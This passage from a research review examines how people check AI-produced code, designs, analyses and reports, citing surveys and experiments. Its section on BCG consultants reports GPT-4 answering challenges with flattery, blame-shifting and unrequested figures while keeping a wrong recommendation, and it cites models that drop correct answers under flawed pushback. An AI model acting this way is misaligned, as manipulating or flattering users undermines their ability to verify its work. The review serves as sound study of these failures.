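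The survey also asked what most often convinces reviewers that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For AI code, 55% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 29% for human code, and 24% chose tests of the risky behaviour, compared with 41% for human code. If reviewers ran out of time to verify part of a change, 44% would block an AI pull request until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a human one.

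To check difficult logic, 65% of respondents said they ran or inspected tests for AI code, compared with 52% for human code. Yet they were less often satisfied by the tests for AI code, perhaps because an agent can write tests based on the same misreading as the code. One respondent wrote that AI code "often looks correct but in fact is not".

They didn't report using more methods, though, and on average chose about three ways of checking difficult logic for either kind of code. When they ranked activities by time spent, running the code moved up for AI pull requests, while writing feedback and considering the design moved down. This would be a shift from one kind of substantive checking to another, because a poor design is a real fault. Less feedback would also mean that colleagues share less knowledge.

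The survey may exaggerate the contrast. Respondents saw each question about human code just before the matching one about AI code, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. People who volunteer for a survey about code review may also be unusually careful reviewers.

### Why the reports and the records differ

Part of the gap arises because survey respondents described what they do when they review code, whereas the GitHub records include pull requests that nobody looked at. The records also don't show reasoning through cases or running the program, the two activities that respondents said they relied on more for AI code.

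That can't explain everything, because a reviewer who holds up a change usually leaves a record of it. In Yu and colleagues' data, reviewers asked for changes in 11.2% of their first-half reviews and 5.6% of their later ones. This drop is hard to reconcile with the 44% of survey respondents who said they would block AI code whenever a doubt remained, unless the code gave reviewers fewer reasons for doubt or they noticed fewer of them.

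Other records support the respondents' accounts. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a second paper by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could be due to stricter reviewers or worse code.

### Whether an AI label changes the decision

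An experiment can remove these differences by showing people the same code under different labels. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) did this with 385 participants in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. Each participant reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a suggested revision to the code. The researchers varied whether the revision was labeled as coming from a human or an AI and whether the code was simple or complex, and they took into account whether the revision was correct.

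The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but complexity did. People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, and there was no statistically supported evidence that this effect depended on the label.

Labels could still make a difference. If half of the participants judged a wrong revision, about 96 people saw one under each label. With groups that small, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 20 percentage points and could easily miss one of 10. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers automatically check much more carefully whenever they learn that an AI wrote something.

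Other experiments have found some effect. Tang and colleagues' 28 participants repaired more bugs when they knew that the code came from an AI. Rahman and colleagues describe a study that predates the current generation of AI, in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when these were labelled as machine-written. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Tang's participants had to find and repair faults, so a warning could direct their search, while Singh's made a single decision about a ready-made suggestion.

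*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also suggests that reviewers may stop noticing AI labels once AI code is so common that nearly every change has one. It points out that a single pull request can mix human code, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs, which one label can't distinguish.

Many programmers suspect that polish matters more than the label. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and forum threads about code review, in which programmers complained that clean, idiomatic code makes reviewers less careful. One described senior colleagues approving code that "looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". This would be a fluency effect, but the researchers collected opinions and didn't test them.

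### What reviewers comment on

A study at Meta provides the most direct evidence on whether reviewers comment on substance or presentation. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort comments from human and AI reviewers by theme.

| Theme | Human comments that led to a change | AI comments, unselected | AI comments that engineers acted on |
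|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% | 46.1% |
| Code quality and maintainability | 19.2% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% | 20.1% |
| Best practices and standards | 7.2% | 30.8% | 3.5% |
| Performance and efficiency | 6.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Code design | 3.6% | 16.2% | 3.3% |

About 70% of the human comments concerned substance, meaning correctness, security or performance. Comments on presentation fall mostly under best practices, which includes documentation norms, or code quality, which includes readability. Even if every comment in those two groups were about presentation, they would make up 26% of the human comments and 54% of the unselected AI comments.

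The comparison between the first two columns is unfair to the AI reviewers. Maddila and colleagues selected human comments that had led to a change in the code, but took a random sample of all AI comments. The human sample may therefore leave out many comments about style that colleagues ignored. When they selected AI comments in a similar way, the themes closely matched those of the human comments.

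That selection must have removed most of the AI's comments. Security comments made up 20.1% of the selected AI comments but only 2.0% of the random sample. If both samples came from the same set of comments, at most about a tenth of that set was selected, even if every security comment was.

In a test on 208 code changes with known problems, the AI reviewer's comments matched about 3% of the problems that human reviewers had identified. A newer system that the researchers designed to pick out the riskiest parts of a change matched about 10%. The test did not count any real faults that either system may have found and people had missed. Still, a comment from an AI reviewer does not guarantee that the AI has replaced a person's check.

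Maddila and colleagues didn't compare human comments from before and after agents began writing code, so their figures can't show whether people's attention has moved. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites an analysis of 19,450 comments on agent-written pull requests, in which reviewers frequently raised documentation, code style and refactoring as well as testing, security and whether the code worked. Without comparable comments on human-written code, this analysis can't show a shift towards presentation either.

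### When code outgrows its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest record of what happens as output rises. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

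The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

The changes in these shares hide an increase in the total amount of review. Suppose the company had 100 pull requests a week at first and 310 later. The published shares, some of them approximate, would then give roughly these numbers:

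| Pull requests per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With a silent human approval | 50 | 150 |
| With no human review | 11 | 100 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests without a human comment rose from 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Judging by these records alone, people did at least as much reviewing in total but less for each change.

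The figures are thus evidence that people checked each change less, not that they checked the wrong things. The share of pull requests with any human comment almost halved, whereas reviewers who had turned to presentation would presumably have kept commenting, but about style. However, He and colleagues didn't sort the comments by topic, so they could have missed a smaller shift towards style. If this company's AI reviewers resembled the one at Meta, they posed the greater risk of checking the wrong things.

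Part of the decline came from company policy rather than carelessness, because late in the study the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Reviewers didn't neglect AI code in particular. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, the AI-labelled ones were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. This helps explain how reviewers can sincerely report strict standards for AI code while the records show thin review. They may review an AI change more carefully than a similar human one, yet have less time for every change because there are so many.

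Open-source projects can't simply assign more staff to review, but they can accept fewer contributions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests fell 18% below its expected level as AI contributions increased. Turning away one-time contributors protects reviewers' time but shuts out some newcomers with good code.

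Thinner review didn't lead to a visible drop in quality at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes that cause trouble, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug in the same repository than to add a new feature.

These measures are better at ruling out a sudden collapse than a slow decline. People revert a change only after they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. A function that counts a return window from the wrong date might wrongly reject returns for months before anyone reverts it. He and colleagues also warn that reverts and early fixes miss many defects, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain.

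Meta has gone further and lets programmers merge some changes without prior review by a colleague, if they confirm that the code is correct. Maddila and colleagues report no defects traced to these changes, but 0.33% of them were reverted, about twice the usual 0.17%. The programmers had chosen to take part and only some changes qualified, so the lack of prior review may not explain the difference.

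## Design work that looks finished from the first draft

Designers have long left early drafts looking rough to keep reviewers' attention on substance. AI design tools skip that stage and turn the first prompt into a polished screen or picture. Some experiments support the fear that polish distracts people from what a design is for, but others found no effect. The most detailed evidence on effort comes from illustrators, who stopped sooner rather than polishing for longer.

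### Why designers sketch

The design company IDEO says it keeps prototypes rough so that people feel comfortable giving honest feedback (*Rough, rapid, and right in the age of AI*, 2026). Miksovsky (2006), a software designer, described starting with hand drawings, then building a plain working skeleton, and bringing in a visual designer only once the design had settled. By then, many people find it hard to look past the appearance, but they can often try the design out, which partly makes up for this.

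Some designers also deliberately make their work look less finished. In 1992, a designer named Wong reported that when she showed people a working prototype to get feedback on its functions, they commented on colours and fonts, so she began converting her prototypes into paper sketches. *Sketch-based Creativity Support Tools using Deep Learning* (2021) mentions designers who trace over finished renderings in rough strokes for the same reason.

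### Whether rough drafts get better comments

In *Effect of Fidelity in Diagram Presentation*, Yeung, Plimmer and colleagues (2008) gave 30 students five web forms, each containing 22 planted functional errors. The forms ranged from wobbly boxes with handwritten labels to straight lines and Times New Roman. Students had up to 12 minutes to improve each one, for example by moving a question or changing the type of an answer box. They liked the finished-looking forms better, but the more finished a form looked, the fewer changes they made. Part of the drop may be because a neat form has fewer crooked boxes to straighten.

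In an earlier experiment by Plimmer and Apperley, which Yeung and colleagues summarise, participants made significantly more substantive changes to sketched designs than to formal ones. Yet they thought they had changed the formal designs more, because they had spent longer tidying them, which shows that people can badly misjudge where their effort went. The experiment is among the clearest cases in the research of effort shifting from substance to tidying, and it involved no AI.

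Polish can also affect future users' comments. In *Effect of Visual Quality and Animation of Concept Representations on Users' Responses*, Ozcelik Buskermolen, Terken and colleagues (2015) showed 48 people a concept for a hospital room that adapts its light and sound to the patient. Those who saw sketchy pictures gave more elaborate feedback and suggestions and drew more on their own experience. Those who saw refined pictures were more convinced that the room would work as shown. The two groups understood the concept equally well and found it equally appealing.

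Other studies found no effect of polish on feedback, or no consistent one. Bojic, Goulati and colleagues (2011), in *On the effect of visual refinement upon user feedback*, compared a rough and a refined version of a product on video and detected no difference in the number or type of comments. Walker and colleagues, whom Yeung and colleagues also cite, found no difference between rough and polished designs in the usability problems people identified. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, lists a 2010 experiment with a floor sweeper that had the same result. Jensen, Nissen and colleagues (2018), in *Prototyping in Mechatronic Product Development*, drew on 66 interviews about four padlock prototypes and found that polish affected feedback, but not in a consistent direction.

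The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. People who try to use a design will run into a missing step however pretty the screen is, whereas people who only look at a picture have to imagine the step. The floor sweeper fits this explanation, but Bojic's participants only watched a video and still gave similar comments. So designers have a reasonable case for sketching, but the evidence doesn't establish a general rule about how people behave.

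### Starting from a polished screen

In *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when design skips the sketching stage. In August 2025, 12 interface designers and 12 product managers from one software company spent 20 minutes with each of two tools. Google's Stitch turned a written prompt into polished screens. MindSpan, a research prototype, first asked about the app's users and their goals, then offered several design directions, then drew rough screens.

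With Stitch, participants scanned the screens quickly and then made many small changes, such as to fonts and colours. Nobody started over with a new prompt to try a different design. One designer said the approach had "framed my mindset into focusing on visual refinement". In *The GenUI Study* (2025), a software engineer who had used another such tool complained of "too much 'doneness'", which made it hard to throw a design away.

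The tool was partly responsible for this apparent shift of effort toward presentation. At least three participants asked Stitch for larger changes, such as a map view, and it ignored them or failed to produce anything relevant. People also skimmed MindSpan's rough screens. Participants gave both tools a median of 5 out of 7 for screens that let them focus on high-level concepts. For how well the screens matched their stage of work, they gave the polished ones 5 and the rough ones 3. The two tools also differed in much more than polish, so Chen, Du and colleagues can't say which difference mattered.

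Reluctance to start over resembles design fixation, the tendency to stick to an idea one has already seen. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch characters for a chatbot. Everyone saw an example character with 14 distinctive features. A third of the participants worked without help, a third could use Google's image search and a third could use the 2023 version of Midjourney, an AI image generator.

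People with Midjourney copied more of the example than people without help. Based on the published model, a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the example's 14 features without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with AI, so most of the increase also occurred with ordinary pictures. Midjourney was not given the example, but people could carry its features over in their prompts, and some became fixed on the AI's pictures instead. The AI group's ideas were also slightly less original. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also report fewer and less varied ideas, but those estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect.

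### Illustrators who stopped sooner

Unlike these studies, *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, a 2025 working paper from Hong Kong and Shanghai, traced how a design improved with each extra 15 minutes. Chen, Gong and colleagues recruited 219 professional and student artists in China. The abstract calls them professional illustrators, but their average age was about 23 and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design.

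Each participant illustrated two passages from well-known novels and had up to 150 minutes for each. Nobody used AI for the first picture. For the second, 168 participants could use Tiamat, an image generator similar to Midjourney, and about four in five of them did. The other 51 worked without AI again. Everyone received 100 yuan, and the best pictures won prizes of 2,000 to 10,000 yuan, so participants had a reason to keep improving their work.

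The artists recorded themselves working, and 146 supplied usable video. Effort here means time spent. The researchers took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. At least five experts scored each image from 0 to 100 without knowing who had made it or whether the artist had used AI.

Pictures made with AI scored 53 points after 15 minutes, a level that took an hour to reach without it. Further work improved them much less. By 60 minutes, the average gain from another 15 minutes was indistinguishable from zero, while pictures made without AI kept improving until about 120 minutes. Among artists who used the full 150 minutes, AI made no significant difference to quality.

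The artists responded by stopping earlier. Access to AI cut the average time by 24 minutes, and many finished at around an hour instead of working to the limit. They seem to have followed the same rule with and without AI, since in both cases they were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had brought little improvement.

Chen, Gong and colleagues conclude that many artists sacrificed quality to save time. For 36% of those with access to AI, the second picture scored lower than the first. The paper's percentages give this breakdown:

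| Second picture compared with first | Less time | Same or more time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality | 30% | 6% | 36% |
| Same or higher quality | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Total | 77% | 23% | 100% |

These numbers are weaker evidence of a sacrifice than they seem. Artists do better on some passages than on others, so even if AI had changed nothing, roughly half would have scored lower the second time by chance. Of the artists whose quality fell, 83% had spent less time, but so had 73% of the others, and in a sample this size that gap could also be chance.

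Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, though this could also be chance (p = 0.25). Among people using AI, those who worked longer didn't produce better pictures. So the experiment shows a clear reduction in effort, and some artists made worse pictures, but it doesn't establish that stopping early made the pictures worse. As in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, many people stopped when more work brought little reward. The paper doesn't divide the artists' time between tasks such as refining the shading and checking the picture against the passage, so it can't show whether effort moved from checking to polishing.

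### When people think the creative work is done

People may also do less because the work feels less worth doing. Nikolova and colleagues tested this in a 2026 working paper, summarised in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*. They asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to help with a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone rated the same three slogans, but half believed that a marketing professional had written them and half that AI software had.

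The AI label lowered the rated meaningfulness of the task by only 0.07 standard deviations. It had a larger effect on effort, which the researchers measured by inviting people to suggest a slogan of their own. About 26% did so, and the AI label lowered the rate by 3.4 percentage points, or about an eighth. (The summary calls this a 13% increase, but its figures show a fall.)

Overconfidence in AI is unlikely to explain why people were less willing to offer an idea when they thought AI had written the slogans. They rated those slogans as less creative and less persuasive, and saw more room for improvement. However, the participants never worked with an AI, and volunteering a slogan is a different kind of effort from looking for faults in someone else's.

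### What a look at the screen misses

Unlike illustrations, interfaces have to work when people use them, and many possible faults don't show in a picture. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) had five AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, build interfaces for 24 tasks. The prompts implied certain design principles without naming them. Two evaluators checked whether each interface followed those principles and whether it contained what the tool had described in its explanation.

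| Type of task | Principles followed, all five tools | Promises kept (average score from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as grouping information | 63 of 80 | 0.79 |
| Styling, such as readable colours | 59 of 80 | 0.81 |
| Function, such as recovering from errors | 9 of 80 | 0.66 |

ChatGPT accounted for six of the nine functional successes. The two columns use different scoring rules, but together they suggest that the tools' explanations often left out the same functions that were missing from the designs. A reviewer who compares the explanation with the screen won't notice a function that is missing from both. For example, a restaurant's booking page that accepts reservations for days when the restaurant is closed looks like a working page until someone tries one of those dates.

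The ban on outside code libraries may have lowered the functional scores, and newer versions of the tools may do better. Imteyaz and colleagues argue that non-experts are least likely to notice these failures, but they didn't test any reviewers.

There is little evidence on how designers inspect generated screens. Some participants in *The GenUI Study* did look critically, noticing accessibility problems, cut-off button text and misaligned elements, but the study doesn't show what they missed. In *Usable but Conventional* (Romero, Wiese and colleagues, 2026), 92 people rated prototypes without knowing whether a human or an AI had made them. The AI prototypes were rated well for usability and efficiency, but neutrally or negatively for originality. However, a rating of how usable something seems can't show whether a blind customer could complete a booking. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark for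 AI-written design critiques, therefore requires the critic to use the page in a browser, where missing feedback and silent errors show up.

None of these studies measured how much time designers spent on appearance compared with usability or accessibility, so they can't show whether the lower rate of questioning in chats that produced artifacts extends to professional design work.

### When the surface is part of the substance

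Designers can fairly object that this comparison treats appearance as decoration, when in a picture book the pictures are the product. On a screen, type size and spacing affect whether people can find the right button, and colour affects whether they can read it. Under the main web accessibility guidelines, the contrast between ordinary text and its background should be at least 4.5 to 1. A common light grey on white is below 3 to 1. Darkening that grey takes seconds and looks like a matter of taste, but it may let someone with poor eyesight read the page.

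The objection is right about such cases, but not all visual work is substantive. In design, it is more useful to distinguish how something looks from whether it serves the people it is for. Darkening pale text serves them, but choosing between two equally readable blues usually doesn't, unless the colour carries a meaning such as a warning. An illustrator can similarly ask whether a picture fits the passage and conveys its mood.

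By this standard, we can't classify the font changes that Stitch users made without knowing why they made them. One person may have enlarged the type for older readers and another to make the page feel modern, and the recording would look the same. A better sign of checking is whether anyone tried to do what a visitor would, such as booking a table, entering a wrong date and correcting it using only the keyboard.

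## Business and data analysis: persuasive reports with wrong answers

A manager can't quickly test a recommendation to invest in one brand rather than another, the way they could test a booking page by booking a table. They have to judge the argument, and a convincing argument can still reach the wrong answer. In a large 2023 experiment, consultants worked on a case designed to mislead AI. Those who had AI were wrong more than twice as often as those who didn't, yet their reports got higher marks for coherence and persuasiveness. Data analysts are somewhat better off, because comparing two totals can reveal errors that nobody would see in a chart.

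### A case chosen to defeat the AI

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2023) describes the experiment, run with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The "jagged frontier" is the idea that AI can do one task well and another badly even when the two look equally hard to a person. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks related to launching a new shoe, all of them suited to GPT-4, the strongest model available at the time. Those with AI worked about 25% faster and got much higher marks than those without it.

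The other 373 consultants got a case on which the researchers expected GPT-4 to fail. Each had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words to the chief executive of a fictional clothing company with three brands, for men, women and children. The note had to say which brand to invest in to increase revenue, and how to improve it. The consultants had a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed what the spreadsheet's figures meant, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Someone who simply pasted all the material into GPT-4 would get a wrong recommendation.

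The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to write prompts.

| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time | Average coherence score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Across the two AI groups, the share of right answers was 19 percentage points lower than without AI. (The abstract says "19% less likely", but in relative terms the drop is about 23%.)

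Most consultants with AI still got the case right. If those who didn't adopt GPT-4's wrong answer were right as often as the people without AI, then about 16% of the untrained group and 29% of the trained group adopted it. Training seems, oddly, to have made things worse, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.08). If it is real, the training may have taught people to get more out of GPT-4 without teaching them when to doubt it.

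The average consultant with AI left about half of the hour unused, so lack of time doesn't explain the errors. Consultants also had no obvious reason to rush. The best performers earned recognition that could affect their bonuses, and BCG doesn't consider how quickly work was done when appraising it, as long as it arrives on time. Participants in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment also stopped early, but the raw ChatGPT text there scored as well as the versions people edited, whereas the obvious AI answer in the consultants' task was wrong. We still can't conclude that stopping early caused the mistakes, because someone who has accepted a wrong answer also has less left to do.

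### What the graders rewarded

A group of BCG consultants and a group of business students scored how clear, coherent and persuasive each note was, without knowing which brand was the right choice. Notes by consultants who chose the wrong brand averaged 5.3 without AI, and AI raised that score by 1.4 to 1.8 points. A wrong note written with AI therefore scored about 7, compared with about 6 for a right note written without it.

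That comparison is rough, because only 20 people without AI chose the wrong brand. But it shows how a manager who receives both kinds of note could be misled by trusting the more convincing one. Even without AI, good writing was a weak sign of correctness. Right notes by people without AI scored only 0.6 points higher than wrong ones, while individual scores typically varied by more than 2 points. When some writers had AI and others didn't, better writing was instead a sign of a wrong answer.

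This experiment separates presentation from content better than most because correctness has its own score, unlike in Noy and Zhang's experiment. The task has a known right answer, so a well-written note can't earn credit for correctness just by sounding right.

The coherence score also reflects substance, because the rubric gave credit for sound business reasoning and detailed, practical actions. A consultant who picked the wrong brand could still give good advice on how to improve that brand's sales. So AI seems to have improved people's arguments as well as their wording, while leading more of them to the wrong main conclusion. This is worse for reviewers than a purely cosmetic effect, because checking the argument wouldn't have been enough and they would have had to go back to the interviews.

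The researchers used a single case, which they chose because GPT-4 was likely to fail it, so the 19-point drop doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants in their normal work. Current models are far stronger and might well solve this case. Merali's later experiment used stronger models but graded only general quality, so it can't show whether better models' answers are now as correct as they are persuasive. The BCG experiment provides good evidence that total effort fell and that more wrong answers got through. But it didn't record how consultants divided their time, so it provides no evidence that they spent the time they saved on polishing.

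### When consultants challenged the answer

Some consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, including four researchers from the original experiment, studied those exchanges in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 consultants tried to validate the output and that the logs contained 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants, the same number that had access to GPT-4 for this case. If these are the same people, about 70% never challenged GPT-4 in the chat, though they may have checked its answer against the spreadsheet or the interviews.

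The researchers counted checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies and disagreeing with the answer as validation. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI persuasion bombing you* reports 132 validation attempts. The 4,339 prompts probably come from all 244 consultants, since 72 people would each have had to write about 60 in about half an hour. If each attempt was a single prompt, only about 3% of prompts challenged the output.

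The researchers then classified GPT-4's replies by how they might persuade the reader, using Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

- Appeals to credibility included apologies for small errors, visible calculations and replies that shifted the blame, such as "it seems you did not provide any financial data".
- Appeals to logic included comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the original recommendation.
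- Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant, copying their wording and writing "we" as if the two were partners.

In Walsh's account, when a consultant first challenged a recommendation, the AI's reply typically added statistics in favour of it. If the consultant persisted, the next replies contained more apologies, flattery and assurances, and later ones mixed all these appeals. The recommendation stayed the same. Randazzo and colleagues call this escalation "persuasion bombing".

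The name may overstate the evidence. The 72 consultants made fewer than two attempts each on average, so few of them can have seen the whole escalation unless one attempt covered several prompts. Skills4Good AI reports that the pattern held in all 132 attempts, but that means less if apologising, showing a calculation, citing figures and agreeing with the user all count as persuasion, because it is hard to think of a helpful reply that does none of these. Even an honest correction would usually contain an apology and a new figure, and some consultants had asked for a justification, which consists of supporting evidence. Replies that flooded users with "large volumes of unrequested data and analyses", as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* puts it, are harder to excuse.

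More importantly, the recommendation didn't change when it should have. Downes (2026), a researcher and commentator on education technology, doubts even that, because the case may have no correct answer, and adds that a model from 2023 is dated. The model's age is a fair objection. But 84% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the same brand, so the case material does seem to support that choice, although people with the same training can share a mistake. A bigger gap in the evidence is how the replies affected the consultants. To show that the replies caused wrong answers, researchers would need to know what each consultant believed before and after the exchange, and compare these consultants with others who got a short, neutral reply.

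Other models, by contrast, change their answers too easily when challenged. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested what happened when a user disputed a model's answer with a full counterargument. GPT-4.1 switched to the user's position in 36.2% of cases, but favored the user's argument in only 26.5% when it compared the two as a neutral judge. Most other models showed the same pattern, though GPT-4o-mini showed the reverse. The models were also more likely to accept a challenge that came with reasoning, even when the reasoning was flawed.

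The two faults have much the same effect on someone trying to check an answer. Suppose an AI is wrong 30% of the time and backs down in 36% of challenges, at the same rate whether it was right or wrong. After it backs down, the chance that its original answer was wrong is still 30%, so the user has learned nothing. The user also learns nothing from challenging a model that never backs down. Real models probably back down somewhat more often when they are wrong, so a user can learn something by challenging them, but much less than by reading the interview notes. Walsh reports that the researchers also recommend checking facts outside the chat.

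### Checking the procedure and checking the data

Data analysts can check an AI's work in two main ways. They can check the procedure by reading the code, or the AI's explanation of it, and asking whether each step is the right one. Or they can check the data by looking at each step's input and output tables and asking whether the row counts, totals and individual values make sense.

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu and colleagues gave analysts realistic questions with AI-made analyses and watched how they verified them. Analysts often ran quick sanity checks on the data. Experience also mattered, since they had to understand, for example, how sums, averages and counts work to tell whether the AI had grouped the data correctly. Gu and colleagues suggest that analysts use low-stakes work, such as writing up reports, to learn how good AI output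 is, and keep track of which parts of an analysis the AI made.

This fits the recordings by Wang and colleagues, in which skilled workers checked intermediate results more often when a program had produced them. But watching analysts check AI-made work can't show whether they check it less than a colleague's work, or how many errors they would miss in everyday work, when nobody has asked them to check.

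### A chart that counts sales twice

A made-up example shows why checking the procedure may not be enough. A company has two shops in the north and one in the south. Its orders table has one row for each of the month's 1,000 orders. Another table lists each shop's region and manager. The southern shop changed managers during the month, so it has two rows in that table, one for each manager. An analyst asks an AI for a chart of revenue by region, and the AI writes this query:

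```sql
SELECT shops.region, SUM(orders.amount) AS revenue
FROM orders
JOIN shops ON orders.shop_id = shops.shop_id
GROUP BY shops.region
```

The second and third lines are a join, which combines two tables by matching a shared column, here the shop's number. Each order from the southern shop matches two rows, so the join produces two copies of it and the query adds its amount twice.

| Region | Orders | Actual revenue | Rows after the join | Revenue in the chart |
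|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 700 | €72,000 | 700 | €72,000 |
| South | 300 | €45,000 | 600 | €90,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | €117,000 | 1,300 | €162,000 |

The south took in less than two-thirds as much as the north, but the chart's two neat bars show the south 25% ahead. A company that used this chart to decide where to open its next shop could easily choose the wrong region.

The AI's explanation, that the query adds up the order amounts for each region, would sound right, and running the query again would give the same chart. Reading the code might not help either, because the query would be correct if each shop had one row. The problem is in the shops table, which the code doesn't show. An experienced analyst might ask whether any shop appears twice, but someone who reads only the query has no particular reason to.

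Comparing the totals catches the error, because the revenue in the chart adds up to €162,000 but the orders table adds up to €117,000. Counting rows also catches it, because 1,000 orders can't become 1,300 rows. Either check takes one line of code and less time than choosing colours for the bars.

An analyst who checked only the average order value in the south would miss the error, because that average is €150 both before and after the join. Duplicating every order doubles both the revenue and the number of orders. Comparing totals might not reveal the error either, because a join like this one also drops orders from any shop missing from the shops table. If the dropped orders happened to be worth as much as the duplicates, the totals would match.

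Some errors can be found only by checking the procedure. If a company wants revenue without refunded orders and the AI leaves them in, the chart's total will match the orders table exactly, but someone reading the query could see that it doesn't exclude refunds. Analysts therefore need to both compare totals and read the query, though comparing totals is a good choice if they have only a minute.

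Neither check would have caught the BCG consultants' error. The figures in their spreadsheet could add up and still lead to the wrong brand, because their meaning depended on the interviews. No test of the calculation can find an error like that, so someone has to know, or find out, what information is missing from the figures.

### What current models still get wrong

By late 2026, AI models could do a large part of an analyst's work, but the best evidence suggests that the substance of what they produced still had important faults. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require gathering context and using tools, which is closer to office work than answering a set question. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude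 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% by the standards Epoch applies to human work.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A manager who used benchmarks to decide how closely to check each model's work would have checked both equally. Performance also still looked uneven across tasks, since two Claude models matched a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

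In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These faults of substance are hard to check. Suppose an AI correctly reports that revenue in the south was €45,000 but doesn't mention that the southern shop was closed for half of the month. A reviewer could recalculate every figure and find no mistake, but the reader would think that demand in the south was weak. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to explore the data or know the business, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

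A reviewer also can't tell from an average score where the errors are. If a report meets 82% of a rubric, the remaining 18% could be a missing chart label or the most important finding. Epoch worked with professionals in the field to grade the models' output by hand against its own standards. Many users have neither the standards nor the experience, and consultants' reports with AI errors have already reached clients. Epoch's results don't show how many of these faults people would catch, because it didn't study how users review the output.

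Asking another AI to review the work could save time. Walsh reports that Randazzo and colleagues recommend "judge agents", AI systems that criticise other systems' output. A judge agent could probably catch the double-counted sales, since comparing totals is easy to automate, but it may be less useful for deciding whether a report has found what matters. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so a reviewing model could approve an analysis because it favours the same qualities as the model that wrote it.

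## Finished-looking documents that others must check

Reports, emails and court filings written with AI usually go to someone who has to rely on them. If the sender hasn't checked the content, the recipient must check it or accept the risk. Workplace surveys and two well-documented kinds of failure show this happening. They are good evidence that some senders didn't check the content, but there is little sign that those senders spent the time on presentation instead.

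### What colleagues say about the work they receive

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Microsoft staff conducted in July and August 2026. The researchers invited 20,000 employees, received 2,146 responses and kept 1,534 after removing incomplete, inattentive and implausibly fast ones. An optional question asked respondents what counts as good or bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. The researchers classified 991 answers by theme, with help from AI models.

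In 63.6% of the answers, respondents said that senders should at least read and verify the work before sending it. In 187 answers (18.9%), they described AI as moving work to recipients, who had to verify claims, cut unnecessary length or redo the task. One respondent complained of having to "do more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it".

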